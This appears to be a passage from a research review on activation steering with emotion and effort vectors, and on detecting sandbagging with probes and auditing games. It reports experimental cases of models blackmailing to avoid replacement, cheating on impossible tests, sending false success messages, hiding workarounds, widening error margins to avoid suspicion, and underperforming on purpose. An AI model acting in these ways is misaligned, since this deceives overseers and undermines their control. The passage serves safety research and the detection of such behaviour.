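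Reasoning seems to link emotion vectors to destructive actions. Anthropic found that the model was generally less likely to take destructive actions when it deliberated first, apparently because deliberation drew more attention to the risks. Anthropic suggests that positive emotion vectors push the model to act at once, while negative ones push it to stop and think, much as people ruminate when they feel bad.

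The same pattern appeared without steering. Positive emotion vectors were more active just before a destructive action than just before the model paused to think in otherwise similar sessions, while negative emotion and rigour vectors were less active. This makes it less likely that the steering effects came merely from disturbing the model.

The size of the effects is harder to interpret because Anthropic's chart shows the rate with a vector added minus the rate with the same vector subtracted. A large difference could mean that adding "peaceful" caused more damage than usual, that subtracting it caused less, or both. The researchers also chose an earlier version of the model in which destructive actions were more pronounced, and they believe such actions are much rarer and less severe in the final version. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the later model Mythos 5 still sometimes takes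 reckless or destructive actions.

The rigour vectors may be the most useful result for the question of effort. They made the model reason more at a moment when reasoning helped, which is close to what a developer would want from a thorough agent. Anthropic measured whether the model avoided a harmful action, but not whether it then completed the task or checked its work.

### Why amplifying a feature can suppress the action

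In these sessions, amplifying a feature associated with an action often made the model less likely to take that action. When the researchers strongly amplified the feature for unsafe and risky code in the session about the missing credentials, the model stopped searching for them, described the task as unsafe, and declined to continue.

Subtracting the feature also reduced the search, but in this case the model stopped considering the intrusive methods and worked on the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the misaligned action more frequent, but at higher strengths the model began to refuse.

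To explain this, Anthropic suggests that such a feature both represents the action and carries an association that the action is bad. On this account, weak steering can make the action more likely by strengthening the model's representation of it. Strong steering increases the negative association enough to trigger a refusal. As support, Anthropic reports that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature's direction all represented negative, high-intensity emotions, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". The overlap was slight, with a cosine similarity of only 0.13 for those three.

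Steering with a feature for giving up or for retrying could also have an effect that the feature's label doesn't suggest. If the text that most activates a "retry" feature is largely about people regretting that they kept trying, amplifying the feature might make an agent stop. Researchers would have to test positive and negative steering at several strengths before relying on the label.

### Why negative emotion had opposite effects

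Steering toward negative emotions made Sonnet 4.5 cheat more, but it made Mythos Preview act more cautiously. The choice of emotions may explain part of this difference, since desperation suggests urgency and paranoia suggests watching for danger. Even within Sonnet 4.5, nervousness seemed to hold the model back. In a test where an early version could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, it did so 22% of the time without steering. Adding the "desperate" direction raised that rate, and so did subtracting the "nervous" direction.

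The positive emotions are harder to explain in this way. "Calm" reduced cheating in Sonnet 4.5, while "peaceful" and "relaxed" increased destructive actions in Mythos Preview, even though these words mean nearly the same thing. In Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' small security model, the vectors for "calm" and "peaceful" had a cosine similarity of 0.92.

The difference between the tasks may matter more. On the impossible coding tasks, the honest solution had already failed, and the model had to think to find a shortcut. In the coding sessions, the destructive action was an obvious next step, and thinking tended to prevent it. If negative emotion makes a model deliberate more, it could help the model find a way to cheat on the impossible tasks and notice the danger in the coding sessions. Running the same model with the same vectors on both kinds of task would test this.

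Results from another group, reported in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026), fit the Mythos Preview pattern better than the Sonnet 4.5 one. The paper moved models along scales for valence (how pleasant an emotion is), arousal (how intense it is) and dominance (how much control it involves). The probability of unsafe output was 52.7% lower at a valence of −3 than at neutral. Agents produced the highest share of valid plans at intermediate values on all three scales.

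### Emotion or situation?

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) argues that the two Anthropic results look contradictory because the vectors may not represent emotions. On this view, the model represents its situation, including how tight the constraints are, whether it can undo an action and whether anyone is watching. It then continues in the way that usually follows such a situation in its training data. Because people describe situations in emotional language, a vector made from emotional stories will capture part of this representation.

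Suppose s is the part of an activation that represents the situation. It can be split into two pieces:

s = e + r

Here e is the part that is a combination of the 171 emotion vectors, and r is the remainder, which is orthogonal to all of them. A probe along the emotion vectors detects only e, and steering along them changes only e. If the model's behaviour depends mostly on r, steering it towards calm could leave the main cause unchanged, and a monitor based on emotion vectors would not detect that cause.

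Peiris notes that the vectors for paranoia, an emotion, and perfectionism, a character trait, both made Mythos Preview deliberate more and do less damage. That would make sense if both vectors moved the model into a situation that calls for care. During the attempt to prove the unprovable inequality, activation of the "desperate" vector fell when the model found something it could do, and activation of the "satisfied" vector rose although the final proof was wrong. Peiris takes this to mean that the vectors track whether the model has a way forward.

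These points fit the situation view, but they don't rule out the other view. A person who believed a wrong proof was correct would also feel satisfied, so it is not very surprising that the satisfaction vector rises over a wrong proof.

Peiris also argues that if desperation caused the cheating, adding the vector should have made the text sound desperate. But a representation could affect what a model chooses without affecting its wording. Peiris later wrongly describes the desperation result as a change in tone without a change in behaviour. Sonnet 4.5 cheated more, while its tone sometimes stayed the same.

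Peiris proposes to decide between the two views by applying emotion vectors to two episodes in which early versions of Mythos Preview hid what they had done. In one, the model worked around a restriction on editing files and made the workaround delete itself afterwards. In the other, it came across the answer to its task by accident and widened its stated margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. Anthropic reported features for concealment and manipulation in these episodes but did not report emotion vectors. If the emotion vectors stayed flat while those features were strongly active, the vectors would be missing something that matters for safety. If they rose and fell with the features, that would support the emotion view.

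For the failed tasks, Anthropic reported emotion vectors but no features, and Peiris suggests checking the features as well. If features linked to cheating became active before or together with the "desperate" vector, desperation would look more like a symptom of the situation than a cause of the cheating.

Both checks take little work because they use recordings of runs that Anthropic already has, but this also limits what they can show. A flat reading during concealment would not rule out a role for desperation in cheating on impossible tasks. The steering results for Sonnet 4.5 already show that the "desperate" direction can influence cheating, whatever it represents. A more direct test would be to make one vector for being stuck, without using emotional language, and another for desperation in someone who is not stuck, and compare their effects on the same tasks.

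Vectors for situations can also change this kind of behaviour. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* reports a vector for the open model Qwen3.6-27B, made from pairs of prompts that differ in whether a program or a person would grade the answer. Steering towards automated grading changed how often the model cheated and told falsehoods, among other things, and steering towards a human grader had the opposite effect. The researchers are unsure how to interpret this. The result shows that a contrast with no obvious emotional content can have the same kind of effect as an emotion vector, but the grading vector could overlap with emotion vectors.

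*When emotion descriptors fail* falls between the two views. It accepts that these vectors affect behaviour but argues that some of them serve purposes specific to AI systems, including reward hacking, for which no human emotion is a good label.

### Cheating in a small open model

Researchers outside Anthropic have looked for the same effects in open models, where similar emotion vectors seem to be common. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, by van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, found that the main direction along which emotion vectors differ correlates with valence at 0.76 and 0.83 in two open models, close to the 0.81 reported for Claude. Hong (2026) reproduced most of Anthropic's basic findings in Llama 3.1 8B, but steering affected that model's behaviour differently from Claude's.

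*Emotion steering moves cheat* describes an attempt to reproduce the cheating result in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. The prompt describes a coding assistant that has failed seven times at an impossible test and faces shutdown if the eighth attempt fails. The model can answer honestly or use a forbidden trick that makes the solution appear to pass. The researcher made vectors for "calm" and "confident" from pairs of stories, combined them, and tried different tricks in different versions of the prompt. Another language model judged whether each answer cheated:

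| Trick available | Calm and confident subtracted | No steering | Calm and confident added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the solution as verified | 4% | 26% | 44% |
| Copying a stored answer | 0% | 46% | 8% |
| Sending a false success message | not tested | 56% | 43% |

The first row shows a large effect, but in the opposite direction to the one Anthropic found. Adding calm and confidence together made the model cheat more. In the second row, steering in either direction reduced cheating, so the combined vector does not control cheating in general. "Calm" alone hardly changed cheating with the first trick (22% when added and 28% when subtracted), even though its vector pointed in almost the same direction as the combined one (cosine similarity 0.88).

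The researcher also trained a probe on the model's activations as the model wrote its answers. Within a single condition, the probe was good at separating cheating answers from honest ones. The researcher then subtracted the probe's direction from the activations at every token and used two judge models to measure cheating across three conditions. The average change was zero with one judge. With the other, cheating fell by about 9 percentage points on average, but nearly all of the drop came from one condition.

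The researcher concludes that adding a vector works and suppressing one does not. But the steering vectors came from stories and acted at layer 17, while the suppressed direction came from a probe and acted at layer 20, so suppression may have failed because of the direction or layer chosen. The result resembles the earlier cases of Yap's risk probe and Okcu and colleagues' grid-world agent, where a direction that predicted something about the model's decisions gave little control over them.

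Another vector from the same study is relevant to the dispute over emotion and situation. The researcher contrasted stories about AI agents acting with and without authorisation, then removed the part of the resulting vector that pointed along "calm". Subtracting the remaining vector from the model's activations reduced cheating in most conditions, in one case from 65% to 20%. The stories differed in the agent's situation, yet the effect was as large as that of the emotion vectors. But steering with this vector also moved the model's later activations along "calm" and "confident", so the study did not fully separate the influence of situation from that of emotion.

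The measurements are rough, as the two judges agreed only moderately on what counted as cheating. For the suppression experiment without intervention, one judge put the rate of the first trick at 80% and the other at 33%. The researcher trusts only differences of more than about 15 points. The swing from 4% to 44% is well above that. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against text written with the help of language models.

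### Responses to rejection and repeated failure

Models can respond badly to failure even without steering. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 3 27B up to seven times that its answers were wrong, or gave it the same number of neutral replies. They then gave it a chance to misbehave by claiming success on an impossible puzzle, opening a forbidden answer key, agreeing with a false claim or quitting. The model misbehaved 49% of the time after seven neutral replies and 65% after seven rejections. Almost all of the increase came from opening the answer key, which became 38 percentage points more common. Rejection therefore seems to have increased shortcut-seeking much more than quitting.

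Each standard deviation increase in a probe's reading of frustration or desperation was associated with about 1.3 times the odds of misbehaviour (a rise of 0.27 in log-odds). But steering with desperation lowered misbehaviour by 4.0 percentage points, about as much as steering with a random direction of the same size (4.2 points). Jhaveri and colleagues used small steering strengths and regard this result as weak evidence against a causal role.

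Training had more effect. The researchers fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions to word problems, retold in a neutral tone, and on examples of it finding and fixing planted errors. Given the same conversations with seven rejections, the trained model misbehaved 16.3 percentage points less often than the original. It also misbehaved less after neutral replies, so most of the improvement was not specific to failure.

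Training the model to have a joyful character also reduced its frustration, but made it less thorough. It caught 24.5% of planted errors, compared with 40.5% for the original model. This fits the result from Mythos Preview, where steering toward positive emotions reduced deliberation, although this experiment used training instead of steering.

Studies of simpler decisions also found mixed effects. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) used the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player learns from wins and losses which decks of cards pay off over time. Inducing emotions did not significantly change the models' long-run choices on average, but anger made the models less sensitive to penalties, and some models settled on a strategy after less exploration. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026)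 steered small models in strategic games. The models' choices changed, but often unstably and not always in the direction expected from studies of people.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, of the security company Alias Robotics, measured something closer to persistence. They steered a 4-billion-parameter agent on 171 security exercises and ran all of them ten times for each main vector. "Calm" raised the share of exercises solved by 2.1 percentage points and "desperate" raised it by 2.0, although the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.41). The confidence intervals for both increases included zero. An unrelated vector, "docile", lowered the share by 0.7 points.

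The researchers attribute the gains to composure keeping the agent on course and resolve keeping it searching, but their one measure of the agent's behavior after a failure gives this little support. Without steering, the agent repeated a failed command word for word 11.7% of the time, and with steering it did so 11.5% to 15.0% of the time. If the vectors helped, they don't seem to have done so by making the agent repeat failed commands less often. However, the agent could take at most five steps per exercise, so it had little opportunity to persist or give up.

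## Does a steering effect carry over to agents, and is it a change in effort?

Researchers usually tune a steering vector on single chat replies, which are quick to generate and easy to score. In an agent, the same vector acts on a context full of tool descriptions, command output and earlier turns. The effect of vectors that control refusal carries over to agents, but some models need stronger steering than in chat and others need weaker steering. It is not known whether a vector for effort would carry over in the same way. This would also be harder to confirm than for refusal, because a vector that makes an agent wordy, damages it or stops it from finishing can make it look more persistent.

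### Dose-response curves in chat and in agents

To compare two drugs, a pharmacologist gives each at a range of doses and plots the effect against the dose. The curve typically starts flat, rises and then levels off. The dose that produces half the maximum effect, known as the EC50, measures how potent the drug is. Researchers can draw the same curve for a steering vector, with the steering strength α as the dose. A common formula for such a curve is

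effect(α) = r₀ + (r_max − r₀) / (1 + (m/α)^k)

Here r₀ is the level without steering, r_max is the level at which the curve flattens, k sets the steepness and m is the half-effect strength. When α = m, the denominator is 2, so the level is halfway between r₀ and r_max.

Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, measured these curves in both settings for six open models, steering them either towards refusing requests or away from it. The model received the same instruction as an ordinary chat message or inside an agent loop, where it alternated between reasoning and calling dummy tools with fixed outputs. There were 200 instructions for each combination of model and steering direction. Six of the eight combinations gave usable curves:

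| Model | Steered | Half-effect strength in chat | Half-effect strength in agent | Agent as share of chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | towards refusal | 4.84 | 5.85 | 121% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | towards refusal | 17.76 | 17.53 | 99% |
| OLMo-2-7B | away from refusal | 17.88 | 12.38 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | towards refusal | 33.01 | 20.64 | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | towards refusal | 2,319.80 | 1,433.73 | 62% |
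| Qwen2.5-7B | away from refusal | 17.05 | 6.19 | 36% |

Raw strengths can't be compared between models because each model has its own scale. For Gemma, Pinto had to test strengths up to 4,096, while the highest for any other model was 77. The last column instead compares each model's strength in the agent setting with its own strength in chat. To reach half the maximum effect, Gemma needed only 62% as much strength in the agent setting as in chat, so someone who tuned the vector in chat would steer the agent harder than intended. Llama needed 21% more, so its agent would be steered too weakly.

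The evidence for Llama's increase is weaker than the table suggests. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.78 to 1.27, but under a stricter rule for which steering strengths to include, it runs from −0.03 to 1.59. Llama is also the only model that needed more steering as an agent, but such increases may not be rare, because Pinto's criteria for including a model made an increase harder to observe than a decrease.

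The cause of the shift is unclear. One possible cause is that activations were 9% to 14% smaller in the agent setting, so the same vector was a relatively larger push, but this would lower the half-effect strength in every model, including Llama. Another is that the vectors came from chat text, but when Pinto made new vectors from agent text for one model, the shift stayed in the same direction in all 20 comparisons. Before measuring the shift for Gemma, Pinto predicted an increase, but the result was a decrease. For now, a developer has to measure the curve in the agent itself.

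### Why a single strength can mislead

A simpler way to compare the two settings is to pick one strength and divide the effect in the agent by the effect in chat:

T = (effect in agent) / (effect in chat)

A T value above 1 seems to mean that the agent setting amplifies the vector, and one below 1 that the setting weakens it. Pinto computed T at every strength for five combinations, and in all five it was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. For Qwen2.5-7B, steered towards refusal, T went from 10.05 to 0.84, and for Llama it went from 0.07 to 1.11.

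An invented example shows why T depends on the strength. Suppose the half-effect strength is 10 in chat and 6 in the agent, and both curves run from 0% to 100% with k = 2. At a strength of 5, the effect is 20% in chat and 41% in the agent, so T is about 2. At a strength of 30, the effects are 90% and 96%, so T is about 1.07. T is lower at 30 because both curves are nearly flat there.

In that region, T can also fail to show opposite shifts. Llama needed more steering as an agent and Qwen2.5-7B needed much less. Yet T was 1.00 for Llama at a strength of 9 and 1.04 for Qwen at a strength of 53, which would suggest that the effect carried over almost unchanged in both models.

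If a vector lengthens a model's reasoning in chat but adds no steps to an agent's runs at the same strength, the effect might still carry over, because the agent may need a different strength. Jhaveri and colleagues' negative result for desperation was at small strengths, so it leaves this possibility open.

### When incoherent output looks like a result

One of the two combinations that Pinto excluded had the study's largest increase in half-effect strength from chat to agent. For OLMo-2-7B steered towards refusal, the half-effect strength was 16.7 in chat and apparently 37.1 as an agent. The agent's response rose to nearly its maximum at a strength of 30, then dropped to zero at 43 because the model had stopped producing sensible text. Only 23% of its outputs were coherent at 30, and 1% at 43.

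The fitting program treated the collapse as part of the curve, so it fitted a curve that fell as strength increased and placed the midpoint at 37.1, between two strengths that Pinto had tested. Directly reading where the response first crossed the halfway level gave a shift of −3.6, in the opposite direction. Pinto accepts neither number. A rule set before anyone had compared the two had already flagged this combination as unreliable.

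Yap's agent experiment has a similar measurement problem. It counted a run as autonomous if the agent never asked the user for help. At a steering strength of 5, the autonomy vector left the agent unable to make any tool calls, so every run would have counted as autonomous.

This helps to explain what the failed persistence vector did. At a strength of 2, it reduced the number of turns by 0.52 standard deviations, though a persistence vector should increase it. Its largest effect was on the autonomy score, which rose by 1.29 standard deviations because the agent stopped asking for help but did little else instead. All five of Yap's vectors mainly changed whether the agent asked for help or acted, even though they pointed in nearly unrelated directions.

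### What random vectors can rule out

Any sufficiently large change to a model's activations will change its behaviour. Random-direction controls show how much of a steering effect comes from that general disturbance. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used three versions of this control on four open models and seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

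The simplest control uses random vectors of the same length as the steering vector. Another keeps the original example pairs but randomly chooses which member of each pair to label as showing the behaviour, then computes a vector in the usual way. The strictest control scales each random vector until it changes the model's next-token predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector does, because two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts.

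Across 109 steering settings, the real vectors moved the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points. Each control had an average effect close to zero, so the effect depended on the vector's direction, not just its size.

Some plausible vectors fail this test. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off. Steering along a direction from a probe worked no better than steering along random directions.

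If a steering vector has a larger effect than every random vector, its direction matters, but it may not represent the trait it is named after. An "effort" vector could pass this test by making the model talk more or by suppressing the token that ends a reply. Researchers need several measures of behaviour to rule out these explanations.

### Damage that multiple-choice tests miss

Researchers often check whether steering has damaged a model by giving it a multiple-choice test. Raj chose settings that appeared to lower scores by at most three percentage points on each of three such tests, then had the steered models solve GSM8K word problems, which require written working. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 points. This average is a rough estimate, because there were only 64 problems and the drop was statistically significant in just 14 of 56 settings.

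Some steered answers had not ended after 4,096 tokens. Raj compared groups of three answers to the same prompt, one without steering and one for each direction of steering. In 12 of 288 groups, all from Llama 3.1 8B, at least one answer was unfinished at that point. A study that measured effort by length would have counted these answers among those showing the most effort.

The intended effect can also disappear in written answers. Steering towards refusal worked on multiple-choice questions, but the models' written answers scored 2.51 for refusal on a 0-to-4 scale, slightly below the 2.62 without steering. A vector for hallucination (making things up) raised the hallucination score by about the same amount whether Raj added or subtracted it.

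*Beyond Multiple Choice* (2026) found similar problems in summaries, where strong steering consistently caused repetition and invented facts. Prompting alone preserved quality but gave weaker control. Combining a prompt with moderate steering gave the best balance of quality and control.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models. Stronger effects generally came with more side effects, and no activation-steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without also causing more damage. When the prompts were in languages other than English, the intended effect often survived, but answers became less relevant and less fluent. Similarly, a vector moved from chat to an agent might keep its intended effect but do more damage.

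### Variation between prompts and strengths

A vector that works on average can do nothing on some prompts and have the reverse effect on others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* studied this in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of questions about behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the difference between the two activations in a training pair pointed in a similar direction for every pair, and when the two groups of activations, one from each side of the pairs, overlapped less along the vector.

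Persistence may do badly on the first criterion. An agent might keep going by retrying a command after a network fault, by looking for a different cause of a bug, or by working through a long list of pages. If these behaviors involve different directions in the activations, the average of those directions may not align closely with any of them.

The second criterion is less certain, because Bas and Novak found no relationship between separation and steering success across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B (correlation −0.05). But the two studies measured separation differently. Two groups can overlap even when their averages are far apart, if the examples within each group vary a lot.

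The meaning of a vector can also change with its strength, as in Hewitt's experiment with one vector and four tasks. Hewitt optimised that vector to produce this result, so vectors made by averaging activations might not behave the same way. Hewitt argues that there is no good reason to regard averages as more natural. The experiment proves that vectors can behave this way, but not that they commonly do.

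Yap's tool-use vector, which came from a probe, did show an abrupt change of this kind. At a strength of 2, the share of scenarios in which the agent made no tool calls rose from 38% to 58%. At a strength of 3, the share fell to 26%, and the agent averaged 4.26 calls per scenario, up from 1.34. Most were web searches. Someone who tested only the lower strength might have concluded that the vector made the agent passive.

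Yap's autonomy vector had no clear effect when it acted only while the model was writing, but it worked when it also acted while the model read its prompt. Other vectors, such as the exploration vector of Rahn and colleagues, do work during writing. The difference may come from the unusual architecture of Yap's model, in which most layers carry information forward in a running summary.

### When a model recovers despite the steering

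Large models can sometimes undo part of a steering effect while the steering is still on. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards unrelated topics. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate a probability while being steered with a feature for body positions. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better answer.

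Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in this way in 3.8% of steered responses. The rate was below 1% in the four smaller models, and no model restarted in 7,892 responses without steering. Recovery was most common at intermediate steering strengths, because weak steering left little to correct and strong steering made the output too repetitive for the model to recover.

Reading the off-topic text is enough to make the model restart, even if it doesn't detect the steering. McKenzie and colleagues had the unsteered model continue the off-topic openings, and it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model did in a matched comparison. Some of the model's features also contribute. Switching off 26 features linked to self-correction lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off random features did not lower it.

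A recovery rate of 3.8% would hardly change the average effect of a vector. But recovery could distort a measure of effort, because a restart adds tokens and looks like a model checking its work. In these experiments, the model was only repairing damage from the steering. Random vectors could cause the same restarts, so a random-direction control should reveal the problem. It is less clear whether a model would resist an effort vector, since extra checking doesn't take the text off topic the way steering toward body positions does.

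### Describing oneself as diligent

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that an effort vector made by contrasting descriptions of diligent and careless characters would work. They steered four open models with vectors for risk-taking, then had the models either fill in questionnaires about their attitude to risk or perform tasks in which they could take risks.

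Vectors made from descriptions of personality changed the models' questionnaire answers more than random vectors did in 31 of 40 tests, but changed their behaviour more than random vectors did in none of 40. Vectors made from the models' own choices during the tasks changed behaviour in all 16 tests, but left the questionnaire answers within the range produced by random vectors.

The researchers could also combine the two kinds of vector to make a model describe itself as cautious while taking more risks, or the other way round. These attempts succeeded in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model.

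This supports the earlier concern that a vector from statements about diligence may capture how an agent talks rather than how it works. Recordings of agents that carried on and agents that gave up would be a better source for the vector. The evidence for this concern is indirect because it is about risk-taking, not effort. Anthropic's vectors for traits such as perfectionism also came from personality prompts, yet they changed what Claude Mythos Preview did.

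### A test for a change in effort

An example with invented numbers shows how a study could distinguish effort from behavior that only looks like effort. A coding agent receives 400 tasks that it can solve and 400 with a permanent barrier, where the right response is to report the problem. It can take at most 80 steps per task. The researchers run every task without steering, with each of four candidate effort vectors, and with 20 random vectors of the same size. They test one of the candidates, vector C, at double strength, so they compare it with a separate set of random vectors at that strength.

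All figures below are invented averages. The first five result columns cover the solvable tasks. "Final version tested" means the agent ran a relevant test after its last edit.

| Condition | Reasoning tokens | Steps | Stopped early | Final version tested | Solved | Steps on blocked tasks | Barrier reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 8,000 | 20 | 30% | 40% | 50% | 25 | 60% |
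| Random vectors | 8,200 | 21 | 31% | 38% | 48% | 26 | 58% |
| Vector A | 10,400 | 27 | 14% | 66% | 61% | 26 | 62% |
| Vector B | 15,000 | 20 | 30% | 41% | 50% | 25 | 59% |
| Vector C (double strength) | 13,500 | 29 | 24% | 22% | 31% | 44 | 33% |
| Random vectors (double strength) | 13,100 | 28 | 25% | 24% | 33% | 42 | 35% |
| Vector D | 14,800 | 39 | 5% | 43% | 51% | 78 | 8% |

To find how much of a change is specific to a vector, the researchers subtract the change that random vectors cause:

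net change = (vector − no steering) − (random − no steering)

For vector A, this gives:

| Measure | Change with A | Change with random vectors | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | +7 | +1 | +6 |
| Stopped early (points) | −16 | +1 | −17 |
| Final version tested (points) | +26 | −2 | +28 |
| Solved (points) | +11 | −2 | +13 |

The "no steering" terms cancel, so the net change is the result for A minus the result for random vectors. The unsteered runs are still necessary because, without them, a vector that did nothing could look helpful only because the random vectors had done harm.

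The results for Vector A suggest a change in effort. The agent leaves less work unfinished, tests its final version more often and solves more tasks. On blocked tasks, it takes about as many steps as before and still reports the barrier, so it has not lost the ability to stop. The researchers would still need to read the logs to check whether the agent used its extra steps to look up existing answers.

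Vector B makes the agent's reasoning almost twice as long but does not change its actions or results. Counting only reasoning tokens would have ranked B above A.

Vector C damages the agent rather than making it more persistent. The agent takes nine more steps than without steering and stops early less often, but it also tests less and solves far fewer tasks. Random vectors at the same strength have almost the same effects, and the step count with C differs from theirs by only one. The logs would probably show the agent repeating commands or losing track of the task.

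Vector D keeps the agent from stopping, even on blocked tasks, where it uses 78 of its 80 steps and reports the barrier in only 8% of cases. Early stopping nearly disappears and the number of steps almost doubles, yet the agent solves about as many tasks as before. Random vectors don't have this effect, so the direction matters. If the study had included only solvable tasks and measured only steps and early stopping, D would have looked like the best of the four vectors for increasing effort.

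These differences are more reliable with more tasks. If we treat every run as independent, the standard error of A's 13-point gain in tasks solved is about 2.5 points with 400 tasks. With 50 tasks, the number of scenarios in Yap's experiment, it would be about 7 points, and the gain could more easily be chance. Using more random vectors would also make a chance result less likely. If A were no better than a random vector, it would still beat all 20 about once in 21 attempts.

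An agent can put in more effort without taking more steps. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) describes an agent run that took 33 steps without steering and 14 with a vector that strengthened features for early planning. Another vector in the paper strengthened features for searching and weakened signals for ending the task too soon. If a vector reduced the steps in the table from 20 to 14 while the agent tested and solved more, the drop would reflect better planning rather than less effort.

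A fuller study would add a condition that uses a prompt to tell the agent to keep working and check its results, since prompting may have the same effect as steering with less damage. It would also repeat the whole table at several steering strengths, tested in the agent rather than in chat, because the useful range may be narrow.

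## Can internal signals reveal that a model is underperforming on purpose?

Internal signals can strengthen or weaken a suspicion of sandbagging, but they don't yet reliably separate sandbagging models from honest ones. In a blind test published in December 2025, probes correctly pointed to one of two sandbagging models but also raised false alarms about honest models. Developers who check their own models for sandbagging mostly use another model to read the transcripts, and they have found very little of it.

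### When low effort is evidence of sandbagging

Even a perfect probe for low effort could not by itself identify sandbagging, because models also stop early for other reasons. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes two such cases. In one, a user asked the model to search a knowledge base exhaustively for a survey. The model made one tool call, declared that no relevant papers existed and stopped. In the other, the model wound down a very long session of optimizing low-level code.

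Probes for "instruction violation" and "feeling resigned" flagged these runs. Anthropic then examined them with a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into short descriptions in ordinary language (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). In the first case, the descriptions referred to an exhausted token budget, although the model had 2.43 million tokens left. In the second, they mentioned tiredness and the risk of introducing bugs. The model gave neither reason in its visible text.

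Anthropic warns that the tool can produce false descriptions, so these may not give the real causes. Nothing in either case suggests that the model was trying to look less capable. Emotion vectors are similarly limited as warning signs, since the "desperate" vector also rises when a model is genuinely stuck.

What matters is how much more common a signal is in sandbagging than in honest failure:

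odds of sandbagging after the signal = odds before × (rate of the signal in sandbagging / rate of the signal in honest failure)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 out of 1,000 low-scoring runs are sandbagging and the other 980 are honest failures. A probe flags 90% of the sandbagging runs, which is 18. How far we can trust a flag then depends on the honest runs:

| Honest failures flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
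|---|---|---|
| 90% | 882 | 2% |
| 10% | 98 | 16% |
| 1% | about 10 | 65% |

In the first row, a flagged run is no more likely to be sandbagging than any other run. In the second row, the probe is informative, but about five out of six flags are still wrong. Catching all 20 sandbagging runs instead of 18 would only raise the share of correct flags from 16% to 17%, so reducing false alarms would help more.

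A second probe with the same error rates could help a lot. If its errors were independent of the first probe's, about 62% of the runs flagged by both would be sandbagging. But if both probes also respond when, for example, the model underestimates its remaining token budget, they will raise false alarms on the same runs and the second will add little.

### A blind test of sandbagging detectors

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic tested detectors of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in a contest between two teams (Taylor, Black et al., 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). A red team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password. Each sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password, which confirmed that it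 still had the ability. The three honest models could score no more than five points below the models they came from.

A blue team of three or four people then had to identify which models were sandbagging, and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had made the models. It could read the models' activations and compare each model with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model it knew to be honest. The team had 160 person-hours in a first phase without training the models, then 80 more in a second phase when it could train them on a few worked examples.

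To win, the blue team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for both sandbagging models and at 50% or less for all the honest ones. It failed in both phases:

| Model | Truth | Blue team's estimate, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | sandbags on security challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | honest | 91% | 49% |
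| Yew | honest | 95% | 95% |

The team probably exaggerated some of these estimates, because the rules rewarded estimates above 90%. Still, it got only Oak right in phase one, and partly for the wrong reason. It put the chance that Oak was sandbagging at 92% on a reasoning test, where it wasn't, and at only 75% on the security challenges, where it was.

The team based its first-phase verdicts mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. Its predictions would have been somewhat better if it had also used its probe results, but it didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

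### What the probes and features showed

The blue team trained its probes to detect deception in general. It told each model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character, followed this with a true or false statement, and trained a probe to tell the activations for the two characters apart. It then applied the probes to the models' work on the tests.

Cedar's deception scores were high on many tests compared with both the small honest model and Cedar's own activations on ordinary chats. No other model's scores rose so consistently. After the game, the researchers used the password to compare Cedar with itself and found higher scores when it was sandbagging. The difference remained after they controlled for whether each answer was correct, so the probe was not merely detecting mistakes. This is close to the comparison with honest failure needed for the calculation above.

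Tic-tac-toe was an exception, where the probes indicated more deception when Cedar played well than when it blundered. A model can lose a game or fail a security challenge without stating anything false, so a deception probe may have less to detect in an agent's actions than in its answers.

Harmless habits caused many of the false alarms. Baobab and Oak both overused double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions, and the probes responded strongly to both habits. The blue team could see this but had no clean way to correct for it.

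One precaution that did work was instructing the models to sandbag and checking whether their deception scores rose as their performance fell. Oak's scores did not rise, so the team disregarded Oak's probes. The researchers later confirmed that these probes gave no higher readings when Oak was sandbagging than when the password unlocked it.

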